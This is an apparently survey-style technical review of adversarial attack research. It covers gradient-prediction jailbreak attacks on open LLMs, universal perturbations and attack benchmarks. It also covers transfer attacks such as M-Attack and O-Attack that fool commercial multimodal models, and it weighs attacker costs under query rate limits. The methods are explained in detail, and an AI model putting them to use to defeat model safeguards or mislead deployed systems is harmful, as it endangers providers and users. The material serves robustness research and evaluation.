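Ciosek and colleagues judge attacks mainly by successful-attack throughput, the success rate multiplied by the number of perturbations generated per second. The table shows their FGSM results on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The results exclude requests that the model answered without any attack.

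| Model | Gradient | Perturbations per second | Success rate | Successful attacks per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Exact | 5.1 | 12.6% | 0.65 |
| | Predicted | 60.5 | 6.8% | 4.11 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Exact | 6.3 | 24.5% | 1.5 |
| | Predicted | 73.4 | 11.6% | 8.49 |
| Llama-2-7B | Exact | 7.4 | 18.6% | 1.37 |
| | Predicted | 47.4 | 15.4% | 7.28 |

On Qwen3-4B, predicting the gradient makes the attack about 12 times as fast but nearly halves its success rate. Successful attacks rise from 0.65 to 4.11 per second, the 532% increase reported in the paper's abstract. The success rates correspond to 39 of 309 prompts with the exact gradient and 21 with the predicted one. Because there are so few successes, the 95% interval for the faster attack is wide, from about 2.5 to 5.9 successes per second, but it is still well above the interval for exact FGSM.

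Removing the backward pass would by itself make the attack only two or three times as fast, depending on whether the software had been computing gradients for the weights. Most of the remaining four- to sixfold speedup probably comes from stopping at a middle layer, which ordinary FGSM cannot do because an exact gradient needs the model's final output. In one test on Qwen2.5-3B, the predictor used the hidden state at layer 9 of 36.

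Successful-attack throughput is a suitable measure for someone who has unlimited inputs and doesn't mind which ones succeed. Given only 1,000 prompts, the fast attack would use them all in 17 seconds and succeed on about 68. PGD with ten exact steps would take more than half an hour but succeed on about 356, based on its measured success rate of 35.6%. Taking more steps didn't help with predicted gradients. On Qwen3-4B, their success rate fell from 6.8% with FGSM to 3.9% with ten steps of PGD, and Ciosek and colleagues suspect that the prediction errors build up from step to step.

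The timings also cover only the generation of the perturbation. To check whether an attack worked, the attacker has to generate the model's answer and judge it. If this adds more than about 0.2 seconds per prompt, exact FGSM produces more confirmed successes per second on Qwen3-4B, because its higher success rate then outweighs the time saved by the faster attack.

Ciosek and colleagues also chose the perturbation budget that gave the predicted gradients the highest throughput. Exact FGSM might have done better with a budget tuned for it.

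### Weaker results and the cost of training the predictor

The method did much worse on JailbreakBench, a second set of harmful requests. None of the six embedding attacks with predicted gradients succeeded on any of the 50 prompts tested on each of Qwen3-4B and Llama-2-7B. Exact FGSM succeeded on 6% of the prompts for each model, and exact PGD with ten steps succeeded on 30% for Qwen3-4B and 26% for Llama-2-7B. Zero successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%, so the difference from exact FGSM could be due to chance, but the difference from exact PGD could not.

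The results on Qwen2.5-3B were mixed. Prediction lowered FGSM's success rate from 22% to 4%, but raised that of FGM from 8% to 22%. (FGM, the fast gradient method, moves along the gradient itself instead of its sign and limits the $L_2$ length of the step.)

A follow-up test with FGM on HarmBench shows that more accurate gradient predictions do not always make an attack more successful. A predictor trained on HarmBench prompts had a cosine of 0.39 with the exact gradient, matched 61.0% of its signs and succeeded on 12.6% of prompts. A predictor trained on JailbreakBench was less accurate, with a cosine of 0.33 and 59.4% of signs matched, but succeeded on 20.7%. The exact gradient succeeded on 6.1%. To first order, no step of the same length raises the score used by FGM more than a step based on the exact gradient, so this score is probably a poor guide to whether the model will give a harmful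 answer. In the main experiment, which used the same model and prompts but tuned the settings separately, FGM with predicted gradients succeeded on 3.4%.

The attacker must also train the predictor before the first attack. The number of inputs needed to recover that time is

$$N = \frac{T_{\text{train}}}{t_{\text{exact}} - t_{\text{predicted}}}$$

In the FGM test on Qwen2.5-3B, training the predictor took between 159 and 260 seconds, and prediction saved about 0.12 seconds per prompt. It therefore took between 1,280 and 2,113 attacked prompts to break even, depending on the training data. The HarmBench test had only 294 prompts, so training took longer than the time saved. With training time included, the predictor trained on HarmBench produced about 0.14 successful attacks per second, compared with 0.45 for the exact gradient. These figures cover one attack on one model and leave out the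 search for good settings, which tried about 156 combinations in its first phase alone. Ciosek and colleagues give no break-even point for their main FGSM result.

Prediction was more reliable in Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that changes a prompt one token at a time. GCG uses the gradient to list promising replacements, runs the model on a sample of them and keeps the best. Errors in a predicted gradient can make the list worse, but GCG still tests candidates on the model before choosing one. Success rates stayed about the same. On Qwen2.5-3B with HarmBench, for example, the rate was 50.9% with predicted gradients and 49.4% with computed ones. Wherever GCG succeeded at all, successful attacks per second rose by a factor of 2 to 2.4. The gain is smaller than for FGSM because GCG spends much of its time on forward passes testing candidates, and prediction doesn't remove those.

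### Could it speed up a transfer-based attack?

Gradient prediction needs white-box access, because the attacker needs exact gradients to train the predictor and hidden states to run each attack. A victim model that returns only its answers provides neither. The perturbed embeddings also can't be used directly against a service that accepts text, because they generally don't correspond to any sequence of tokens.

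A black-box attacker could still predict perturbations on a surrogate model, then submit them to the victim model. Ciosek and colleagues did not test this. Their transfer experiments move the predictor from one set of prompts to another but keep the same model, and no later study seems to have tried the perturbations on a second model.

Attacks that use predicted gradients might transfer well between models, because a predicted gradient approximates the average gradient over all inputs with the same hidden state, and averaging over nearby images is one of the best ways to improve transfer between image classifiers. But the method already loses much of its strength on the model it was trained for, and Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues found that attacks on the internal representation of words rarely transfer between independently developed models. Every experiment so far used a language model,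 so for image attacks someone would first have to show that a linear map can predict an image classifier's gradient at all.

### Training a generator

A trained generator also moves work to an earlier stage, since each new input then takes only one forward pass. Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*, attack classifiers of time series, such as records of electricity use. Their generator $G$ takes a series $x$ and outputs a perturbation:

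$$x' = x + \epsilon \tanh(G(x))$$

The tanh function keeps every value between −1 and 1, so the change never exceeds $\epsilon$. During training, the victim's weights stay fixed while the generator learns to push the victim's predictions towards the wrong one of two classes. During the attack, the sign function replaces tanh so that every input value changes by the full $\epsilon$.

Baronov and colleagues tested three types of classifier on each of three datasets. The generator changed the classifier's answer more often than ten-step iterated FGSM in three of the nine combinations. In the worst case, it changed 45.6% of the answers, while iterated FGSM changed 88.7%. The generator's figures are the best from several designs, so an attacker who had to pick one design in advance might do worse. Baronov and colleagues report that the generators were the fastest attacks they tested, but show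 the times only in a chart.

The method requires the victim's gradients during training, although the paper describes the setting as black-box. Baronov and colleagues point out that a generator still works when its architecture differs from the victim's, but this does not show that it can fool a classifier whose gradients were not used in training.

Their second training method reduces the need for gradients. The attacker runs iterated FGSM once on every training example, stores the perturbations and trains the generator to imitate them without further access to the classifier. Baronov and colleagues call the success rate of iterated FGSM a hard upper limit for the generator, but one of their generator designs exceeded it on two classifiers.

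Training takes longer for photographs. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) reports up to 4 hours for one pass through the ImageNet training set on an RTX 4090, or up to 7 hours with two surrogates combined. After training, generating an example is about as fast as running an iterated attack, or faster.

Liu and Wang's timings on the same type of card allow a rough estimate of the break-even point. Momentum FGSM took 0.37 seconds per image, so even a generator that worked instantly would have to produce about 39,000 images to save 4 hours. It would need only about 950 images to save the same time over their slowest combination, BSR with LI-Boost, which took 15.21 seconds per image. A generator is therefore worth training for a large batch, or when the alternative is a slow transfer attack.

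### One perturbation for every image

A universal perturbation reduces the computation per image even further. The attacker computes a single pattern and adds it to every image, so attacking a new image takes one addition and no pass through any model.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, computed such a pattern for microscope images of tissue. The models they attacked turn an image into a list of features $\phi(x)$, which a simple classifier then uses to recognise the type of tissue. They looked for the pattern $\delta$ that changes the direction of these features most:

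$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\big(\phi(x_i),\, \phi(x_i + \delta)\big)$$

With 900 training images and a budget of 20 levels out of 255, generating the attack took about 13 minutes on an RTX 4090. Using all 100,000 training images made no significant difference. Averaged over the 7,180 test images, 13 minutes is about 0.11 seconds per image, and this average falls with each additional image.

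They also made perturbations for single images and for single types of tissue. Without an attack, the accuracy was 97.37%.

| Perturbation made for | Accuracy on the images used to make it | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| One image | 0.00% | 95.00% |
| One type of tissue | 1.42% | 29.80% |
| All images | 14.10% | 12.27% |

The universal pattern is slightly weaker on the images the attacker already has, but it is the only one of the three that works equally well on new images. There are nine tissue types, so an accuracy of 12.27% is close to guessing.

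The pattern also transferred to other pathology models, though less evenly. It lowered the accuracy of Virchow2 from 97.23% to 25.52% and that of Prov-GigaPath from 96.42% to 48.69%. On a separate collection of tumour images, accuracy fell by about 20% across the models. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. Wang, Yang and colleagues conclude that proprietary diagnostic systems are also at risk, but they tested only seven public vision transformers, none of which was part of a working clinical system.

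Attackers may have reasons besides speed to use a universal perturbation. *LAMP* (2026) considers an attacker who posts images online without knowing which of them a multimodal model will receive together, or in what order. A perturbation computed for one particular set of images would be of little use to this attacker.

Universal perturbations can also protect photographs. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) adds one to photographs to stop image generators from editing them. The image-specific methods in the same study need 100 iterations for each new photograph.

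### Who gains from speed

Faster generation helps most when the same person runs both the attack and the model. Robustness testers do this, and they may need thousands of adversarial examples each time a model changes. However, attacks that gain speed by becoming weaker can miss vulnerabilities. On JailbreakBench, none of the six embedding attacks with predicted gradients succeeded against Qwen3-4B or Llama-2-7B, although ten-step PGD with exact gradients succeeded on more than a quarter of the prompts for each model.

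Adversarial training needs new adversarial examples at every training step. An ordinary step takes one forward and one backward pass. Ten-step PGD adds ten more of each, so training takes about eleven times as much computation. FGSM only doubles the computation. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested using their fast methods to speed up adversarial training.

Ciosek and colleagues suggest using gradient prediction for adversarial training but did not test it. The main obstacle is that training keeps changing the model, while the predictor is fitted to one fixed version. With 64 examples per step, reaching the break-even point of 1,280 to 2,113 examples would take 20 to 33 training steps, and the predictor would have to remain accurate throughout. It would also have to compete with methods that get the adversarial gradient with almost no extra computation, by reusing the backward pass that training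 already performs.

Faster generation also helps attackers who work offline, because they can compute a large set of examples on surrogates in less time or on cheaper hardware. The victim's operator sees none of this work. An attacker who has downloaded an open model can also test every example on it without sending queries to anyone.

### When the victim model sets the pace

An attacker who depends on queries to a remote service gains very little from faster code. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) notes that providers often limit how many queries a user can send in a given time. Suppose the limit is one query per second, a figure chosen only for illustration. STROKE, the attack with coloured strokes by Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, needs an average of 796 queries per image, so each image takes

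$$\frac{796 \text{ queries}}{1 \text{ query per second}} = 796 \text{ seconds} \approx 13 \text{ minutes}$$

The 0.22 seconds of computation that STROKE needed in the paper's own test hardly matter. IMPACT needed about 100 times as much computation, but with 839 queries it would take a little over 14 minutes per image, only 8% longer than STROKE. STROKE's computation would take as long as its queries only if the service accepted about 3,600 queries per second.

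A strict rate limit would hinder an attacker more than slow answers would, because STROKE compares 25 strokes at a time and an attacker could send those 25 queries together. If each answer took one second and the service set no limit, the 796 queries would take about half a minute. If the service accepted only one query per second, sending queries together would save no time.

Under such a limit, the attacker can save time only by sending fewer queries. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* started Sign Flip Attack, a hard-label attack, from a universal perturbation, which reduced the average from 10,522 queries per image to 2,350. At one query per second, the time per image would fall from almost three hours to 39 minutes. Half the images needed at most 12 queries, so the other half averaged about 4,700.

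A transfer-based attack sends a single query per image, so the speed of the attacker's computer can matter again. BSR took 0.79 seconds per image in Liu and Wang's tests, just fast enough to use every query the service would allow. With LI-Boost added, one graphics card could generate images for only about one in 15 of the permitted queries.

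## Independent benchmarks that re-test published attacks

Researchers who propose an attack usually also choose the surrogates, the victims, the perturbation budget and the earlier attacks to compare it with. These choices can matter more than the attack itself, and can make the same attack look almost useless or very strong. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026) gives an example with plain PGD. Images made by running PGD on a standard ResNet-50 fooled three other standard classifiers 2.8% of the time on average at a budget of 4/255, and 6.2% of the time at 16/255. Images made by running it on an adversarially trained Swin transformer fooled the same three classifiers 78.3% of the time on average at 16/255.

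A benchmark still involves these choices, but it applies the same ones to every attack. The people who build it also usually have less to gain from a particular attack winning.

### What BlackboxBench found about query costs

Zheng and colleagues rebuilt 29 query-based and 30 transfer-based attacks from 2017 to 2023 in one code base, BlackboxBench. They divide every query-based attack into choosing a starting image, querying the victim, generating a change and deciding whether to keep it. Square Attack, for example, starts with stripes, queries the victim, generates a random square and keeps it only if the margin falls. They divide transfer-based attacks into transforming the image, computing the gradient, turning it into a direction and taking the step. DIM alters only the transformation, and momentum FGSM alters only the direction. A tester can swap one part and keep the rest to see whether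 a gain comes from the new idea or from a better starting point.

The benchmark comprises 14,950 evaluations on CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet, one for each combination of attack, setting, victim model and dataset. CISA ranked first among hard-label attacks and MCG among score-based attacks. Among transfer-based attacks, SIA did best without a target label and the Bayesian Attack did best with one. The ranking is already dated, because BSR beat SIA in Liu and Wang's later tests, and OPS, RIBA and STROKE are all newer than the collection.

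The findings about what increases the number of queries should remain valid for longer. Every kind of query-based attack needed more queries for images far from the victim model's decision boundary. A paper's average query count therefore depends on its images as well as its method, so averages from different image sets are hard to compare.

The victim model's architecture also matters. ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 resisted query-based attacks better than ResNet-50 and VGG-19, and the order was similar in the GreedyPixel tests. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to smoother decision boundaries in the first two models and more fragmented ones in the others. But smoothness alone should help an attacker, because it makes the gradient easier to estimate. More likely, a fragmented boundary passes close to more images, in which case the effects of architecture and distance to the boundary partly overlap.

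Score-based attacks that use surrogates, such as MCG and BASES, needed fewer queries and smaller changes than those that don't. Several transfer attacks that target meaningful features, including FIA, NAA and DRA, needed larger perturbation budgets to stay effective. This is a reason for caution about DRA's second place in the review by Wang and colleagues, who tested only a budget of 16/255.

### Do queries improve an ensemble attack?

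Some ensemble attacks compute adversarial examples on surrogates and use the victim's answers to adjust them. BASES, for example, reweights the surrogates after every query. Papers on such attacks report high success rates with few queries. In *TransferBench*, Brau, Pintor and colleagues (2025) argue that the tests behind these claims were too favourable. Earlier researchers had not examined how the choice of surrogates affects the results, how the attacks perform against robust victims, or whether the attacks need the queries at all.

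TransferBench tests attacks in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with different combinations of surrogate and victim models, including robust victims. It compares attacks that use the victim's outputs to refine an example with baselines that do not. Brau and colleagues found that this refinement brought little or no benefit, and that existing methods did not generalise to the harder settings.

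This seems to contradict the large savings from surrogates in earlier experiments, such as the 30 to 60% reduction in queries in *PriSM*. But the two comparisons differ:

| | Both attacks have | Only one attack has |
|---|---|---|
| TransferBench | Surrogates | Feedback from queries |
| PriSM | Feedback from queries | Surrogates |

Suppose a query-based attack without surrogates needs 1,000 queries for each of 100 images. Adversarial examples made with surrogates fool the victim on 80 of the images, and adjusting the surrogates' weights with a few queries raises this only to 81. If the attacker instead submits the 100 unadjusted adversarial examples and runs the query-based attack on the 20 that fail, the total is 20,100 queries, or an average of 201 per image, so the surrogates save about 80% of the queries even without the adjustment.

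Suya and colleagues' combination of transfer and Square Attack saved queries in the same way, cutting the average from 2,317 to 117. If the images on which transfer failed needed at least 2,317 queries each, they made up no more than about 5% of the total. Those images still required queries, but Square Attack used them to search the image directly and was not limited to changes the surrogates suggested.

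That limit may explain why adjusting an ensemble helps so little. With ten surrogates, BASES can adjust only ten weights, and if no combination of them produces an image that fools the victim, more queries won't help. Djilani and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at 16/255 with BASES and with TREMBA, which searches the compressed space of a generator trained on surrogates. Doubling the queries raised the success rate of BASES from 13.76% to 14.05% and that of TREMBA from 32.67% to 37.79%.

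TransferBench therefore casts doubt on using queries to fine-tune a set of surrogates, but not on using surrogates to reduce the number of queries in a long search. A paper that attributes an ensemble attack's success to queries should also report how often the same surrogates succeed without refinement.

### Attacks on robust models

Most papers on transfer attacks test mainly undefended models. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani and colleagues tested published attacks on two versions of ResNet-50, a standard one and an adversarially trained one. They used 5,000 ImageNet images and counted an attack as successful if it changed the model's predicted label. Most of the transfer attacks used a single standard WideResNet as the surrogate, but TREMBA used four standard surrogates and BASES used ten.

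| Attack | Standard, 4/255 | Robust, 4/255 | Standard, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum FGSM | 57.77% | 1.53% | 88.79% | 10.52% |
| Admix | 77.90% | 2.54% | 98.28% | 14.24% |
| LGV | 90.11% | 1.33% | 99.66% | 15.16% |
| BASES | 81.08% | 2.83% | 99.56% | 13.76% |
| TREMBA | 89.56% | 3.56% | 99.84% | 32.67% |

Another table in the paper gives Admix a success rate of 99.95% on the standard model, which is probably a mistake. The table doesn't state its budget, but its other ten results for the standard model exactly match those at 4/255. The 99.95% is also higher than Admix's result at 16/255, even when that uses five times as many steps. It would make Admix's fall to 2.54% the steepest of all, but the fall from 77.90% is steep enough to support the same conclusion.

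In their tests, a robust ResNet-50 from the RobustBench leaderboard still had many adversarial examples within the 4/255 perturbation limit. AutoAttack, with full access to the weights, succeeded on 43.84% of images. The transfer attacks found very few of these examples. Square Attack, which uses no surrogate, succeeded on 16.05%, several times as many as TREMBA. It was allowed only 1,000 queries per image, a tenth of the usual limit, so it might do better with more.

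The comparison for Square Attack on the standard model is less clear. Djilani and colleagues report that its success rate drops from 79.04% to 16.06%, but elsewhere they give a rate of 79% for a test at 16/255 with twice as many queries. If the two 79% figures are the same result, part of the drop comes from the smaller budget.

They then tested stronger defences from the same leaderboard, which ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. These models generally resisted the black-box attacks better too. The second-place model, which combines a robust network with a standard one, was an exception. BASES fooled it on 4.77% of images, compared with 1.26% for the first-place model, a robust Swin-L. Examples computed on standard surrogates presumably still worked on the second-place model's standard network.

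These poor results for LGV carry some weight because Maxime Cordy, one of the three researchers behind RobustBlack, also co-wrote the paper that introduced LGV.

Newer attacks have not closed the gap. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* covers attacks published up to 2026, including OPS. With a perturbation limit of 4/255, OPS examples generated on a standard ResNet-50 fooled a robust ResNet-50 on 2.2% of images, the highest rate among the seven attacks. OPS reached 60.9% against an adversarially trained model in the review by Wang and colleagues, but that test used a more lenient limit of 16/255.

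### Stricter rules for measuring transfer

The July 2026 study also questions the usual test at 16/255, because a change that large may fool many models by damaging the image's content, even if the models share no particular weakness. The study therefore uses a budget of 4/255 for its main test. It adds a targeted test at 16/255, in which the attack must produce one chosen label, because general damage rarely does so. It uses only images that every model in the comparison labels correctly before the attack, with 500 images in most tests.

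The table shows average success on ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B, all undefended, for attacks computed on a standard ResNet-50.

| Attack | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| BFA | 51.4% | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% |

With the smaller budget, all four attacks still fooled the ResNet-50 on at least 96% of images, so the fall came from worse transfer, not from a failure to find adversarial examples. A success rate measured at 16/255 is a poor guide to how well an attacker would do if they could change each value by only four levels.

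The successes at 16/255 may not come mostly from damage to the image. PGD had the same budget of 16 levels and succeeded only 6.2% of the time, so a large change is not enough by itself, and the pattern of the change must matter too. Testing random noise of the same strength, or asking people whether the altered pictures still show the same object, would help separate the effects of damage and pattern. An attacker who can make changes of 16 levels still benefits from the higher success rates, whatever causes them.

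The targeted test ran for only ten steps, while Wang and colleagues used 300. Even on the surrogate model, BFA produced the chosen label for only 27.0% of images and MEF for 61.8%, so their low transfer rates partly reflect attacks that stopped too early. Early stopping cannot explain the result for PGD, which succeeded on 99.4% of images on the surrogate but never transferred.

Success rates against robust victims need a further adjustment, because few adversarial examples may exist for any attack to find. The study divides a transferred attack's success rate by that of the same attack computed directly on the victim. At 4/255, PGD with full access fooled the robust ResNet-50 on 32.2% of images. Similar training mattered more here than similar architecture. Examples from a standard ResNet-50 fooled the robust one on 0.4% of images, about 1% of the full-access rate. Examples from a robust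 Swin-B, which has a very different design, fooled it on 7.0%, about 22% of that rate.

The same study found much more transfer between purification defences, which try to clean an image before a classifier sees it. PGDTransfer, a version of PGD that works through both the cleaning step and the classifier, succeeded on 80.4% of images on average at 4/255. The defences ranged from simple filters and JPEG compression to diffusion models. Each test used the same ResNet-50 after the cleaning step, and the attacker had its weights. This isolates the weakness that the cleaning methods share, but a real black-box attacker would also have to guess the classifier and would probably succeed less often.

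### Do robust surrogates transfer better?

The attacks in RobustBlack's first test all used standard surrogates, which put them at a disadvantage against robust victims. Djilani and colleagues repeated the attacks with a robust WideResNet as the surrogate, adding a robust Swin-B for attacks that use several. Against the robust Swin-L, the success rate of momentum FGSM rose from 0.51% to 8.94%, and that of BASES from 1.26% to 12.55%. But against a standard ResNet-50, robust surrogates lowered success rates by an average of 35.19 percentage points.

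Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, found the same pattern with nine attacks and 181 models. Attackers did better when the surrogate and victim were both robust or both standard. On CIFAR-10, the best attack with standard surrogates raised the average error rate of robust victims by 4.61 points, while the best with a robust surrogate raised it by 17.19 points. A benchmark that uses only standard surrogates can therefore make robust models look safer than they are.

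Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found instead that attacks computed on adversarially trained models transferred better to both standard and adversarially trained victims. They built adversarially trained versions of 36 ImageNet architectures and computed attacks on four small models, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. The attack was MIG, which adds momentum to gradients averaged along a path from a black image to the original.

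The studies report their results differently, so the table converts them to the share of images on which the attack succeeded or the victim model was wrong. For Fenaux and colleagues, it shows results for the surrogate of median robustness. For Djilani and colleagues, it shows averages over eleven attacks on one standard and one robust victim model.

| Study | Victims | Standard surrogates | Robust surrogates |
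|---|---|---|---|
| Awad (ImageNet, 16/255) | Standard | 67.1% | 73.4% |
| | Robust | 51.9% | 86.8% |
| Fenaux (ImageNet, 4/255) | Standard | 57.4% | 32.4% |
| | Robust | 30.0% | 32.6% |
| Fenaux (CIFAR-10, 8/255) | Standard | 77.4% | 26.8% |
| | Robust | 14.8% | 21.3% |
| Djilani (ImageNet, 4/255) | Standard ResNet-50 | 60.1% | 24.9% |
| | Robust Swin-L | 0.8% | 7.0% |

The figures for Awad and colleagues and for Fenaux and colleagues include errors that the victims make without an attack. In the study by Fenaux and colleagues, these error rates on ImageNet were 24.2% for standard victims and 28.3% for robust ones, so robust surrogates added only about four percentage points to the errors of robust victims. These errors make rows hard to compare, but they don't affect the comparison between surrogates within a row, because both surrogates attack the same victims.

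All three studies found that robust surrogates work better against robust victims. Against standard victims, Awad and colleagues found a small advantage for robust surrogates, while the other two studies found a large disadvantage.

Fenaux and colleagues also used each of ten robust CIFAR-10 models, from the least to the most robust, as a surrogate against the other robust models. They found no clear link between a surrogate's robustness and how well its attacks transferred, with correlations between −0.5 and 0.5 depending on the attack. This appears to conflict with the findings of Awad and colleagues, but both results can be true because Awad and colleagues compared robust surrogates with standard ones, not with each other. Ten surrogates are also too few to rule out a moderate link, since a correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant.

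The perturbation budget could explain much of the disagreement about standard victims. Robust models are insensitive to many faint patterns, so an attack on one has to change more substantial features of the image. In Awad and colleagues' example of an ostrich picture, the robust model relied on the head, body and legs, while the standard model relied on the feather texture and the background. A budget of 4 levels may be too small to change such features enough to mislead another model, while 16 may be sufficient. The PGD result from the July 2026 study fits this explanation, because a robust surrogate did extremely well against standard victims at 16/255. However, the robust surrogate in that comparison was a transformer and the standard one was a convolutional network, so architecture may account for part of the difference.

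The surrogates also differed greatly in robustness. Awad and colleagues trained their four small robust surrogates against changes of only 2 levels, and at 4 levels these models kept an accuracy of just 7% to 14% under PGD. Djilani and colleagues' robust WideResNet kept an average accuracy of 51.54% under AutoAttack, a harder test than PGD, even after the random modifications that the Ghost Networks attack makes to it. A slightly robust model may still share enough weaknesses with standard models for attacks built on it to fool them.

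The results for LGV provide some support for this second explanation. LGV continues training the surrogate at a high learning rate before the attack, and Djilani and colleagues found that this reduced the robust WideResNet's accuracy under AutoAttack to zero. LGV then fooled the standard ResNet-50 on 81.34% of images, close to the 87.39% it achieved with a standard surrogate. Momentum FGSM leaves the surrogate's robustness intact, and its success rate fell from 51.62% with the standard surrogate to 15.96% with the robust one.

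None of the studies varied the attack budget and the surrogate's robustness separately on the same victims, so they can't show which matters more. An experiment could test this by training one architecture against changes of 0, 2, 4 and 8 levels, then using each version as the surrogate to attack the same set of victims at several budgets.

At small budgets, an attacker who doesn't know whether the victim is robust has to guess which surrogate to use. Fenaux and colleagues treat this as a game in which the operator also chooses between a standard and a robust model. With the attack VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the victim's error rates were:

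| Surrogate | Standard victim | Robust victim |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Robust | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the operator announces that the model is robust, the attacker uses a robust surrogate and the error rate is 36.41%. If the operator instead keeps the choice secret and uses a standard model with probability $p$, both surrogates do equally well when

$$58.16p + 30.01(1-p) = 34.84p + 36.41(1-p)$$

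This gives $p \approx 0.215$ and an error rate of 36.07%. Secrecy therefore lowers the error rate by only 0.34 percentage points, and only if the operator uses an undefended model about a fifth of the time.

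## Tests on commercial systems and records of real attacks

The earliest attacks on commercial image services targeted classifiers. Papernot and colleagues attacked hosted digit classifiers, and two years later *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) reported a targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision, a general classifier that Google itself had trained.

Most recent tests are on multimodal models, which describe an image or answer questions about it in free text. These models have no fixed list of labels, so researchers usually pick a second picture as the target. The attack succeeds if the model describes the altered photograph as if it were the target. Early results were modest; a 2023 attack on Google's chatbot Bard, cited in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), succeeded on 22% of images.

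### How an image takes on another image's meaning

A multimodal model typically has a vision encoder, a network that turns the picture into lists of numbers called features. The language model works from these features, not from the pixels. CLIP, a widely used family of open encoders, is trained to bring the features of a picture close to those of its caption, so pictures with similar content end up with similar features.

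An attacker can use open encoders as surrogate models. Let $f$ be an encoder, $x$ the original photograph, $x_t$ the target picture and $\delta$ the perturbation. The attacker looks for

$$\max_{\delta} \; \cos\big(f(x + \delta),\, f(x_t)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

With only two features, the original might be at (1, 0) and the target at (0, 1), with a cosine of 0 between them. If the perturbation moves the photograph's features to (0.5, 0.8), the cosine rises to 0.85. The encoder now places the photograph close to the target picture, although a person would still see the original.

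An image that fools one model may not fool another. Li and colleagues found that the perturbations in failed attacks on commercial models looked much like uniform noise, and that about a fifth of the models' answers contained vague words such as "blurry" or "abstract". Their method, M-Attack, takes a new random crop of the photograph at every step, enlarges it to full size and moves its features towards those of the target picture or a crop of it. It averages the similarity over three CLIP encoders. Because any part of the photograph may have to match the target by itself, every part has to carry some recognisable detail of the target.

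Matching the whole photograph to the whole target gave the highest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success on the commercial models. M-Attack reached success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Later in 2025, Jia, Gao and colleagues introduced FOA-Attack in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*. FOA-Attack matches both the features an encoder produces for the whole picture and those it produces for small patches.

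Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found a weakness in M-Attack's random crops. CLIP's vision transformers divide an image into a fixed grid, so moving the crop slightly changes the contents of every cell. The gradients from two crops had a cosine below 0.1 unless the crops overlapped almost completely, so successive steps of the attack pulled in nearly unrelated directions. Their improved version, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients of $K$ crops at each step. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one crop's gradient and $\bar\rho$ the average correlation between the deviations of different crops, the variance of the average is at most

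$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2$$

Ten uncorrelated crops would reduce the variance to 10% of its original value. With a correlation of 0.1, it would fall only to 19%, and no number of crops could bring it below 10%.

### Why the change carries over to closed products

Li and colleagues suggest that all these models have to recognise the same main objects, whatever data and methods their developers used. This is plausible, but outsiders cannot inspect a closed model's encoder to check it.

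The result also appears to conflict with the earlier finding that image jailbreaks do not transfer between multimodal models. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues attributed that failure to the separate adapter that each model learns for its image features. M-Attack may transfer because it imitates the features of an ordinary photograph, which every adapter has learned to translate, while a jailbreak optimised through one language model may depend on unusual features that produce compliance only through that model's adapter. If so, changing what a model reports in a picture is weak evidence that an attacker can make it ignore its safety training.

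### O-Attack

The largest of these tests appeared in September 2026. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested O-Attack on ten models that they class as frontier commercial systems and on 14 other widely used models. They used 1,000 photographs from a 2017 competition as starting images, 1,000 pictures from the COCO collection as targets, and a perturbation budget of 16/255. They computed every perturbation on surrogate models and queried the victim models only to evaluate the result.

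O-Attack makes three main changes to the earlier methods. M-Attack and FOA-Attack use only the final layer of each encoder, whereas O-Attack uses a group of late layers and also compares the image with written captions of the original and the target. It randomly switches off parts of the encoders during the attack, and switches off more of them as the attack proceeds. Finally, it looks for a perturbation that works about equally well on all surrogates and crops. If $\mu$ is the average similarity score and $\sigma^2$ its variance, the attacker maximises

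$$\mu - \lambda \sigma^2$$

for the image comparison, and adds a similar term for the captions. Suppose one perturbation scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 on three surrogates and another scores 0.6 on each. The uneven one has the higher average, 0.63. With $\lambda = 1$, however, its variance lowers the total to about 0.54, so the attacker prefers the even one at 0.60. A perturbation that fails on one of the surrogates is more likely to fail on an unknown model too.

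| Victim model | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 35.0% | 46.5% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8% | 50.2% | 76.4% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (preview) | 38.2% | 48.3% | 66.7% | 80.9% |
| Average of ten commercial models | 36.2% | 44.0% | 65.5% | 77.1% |

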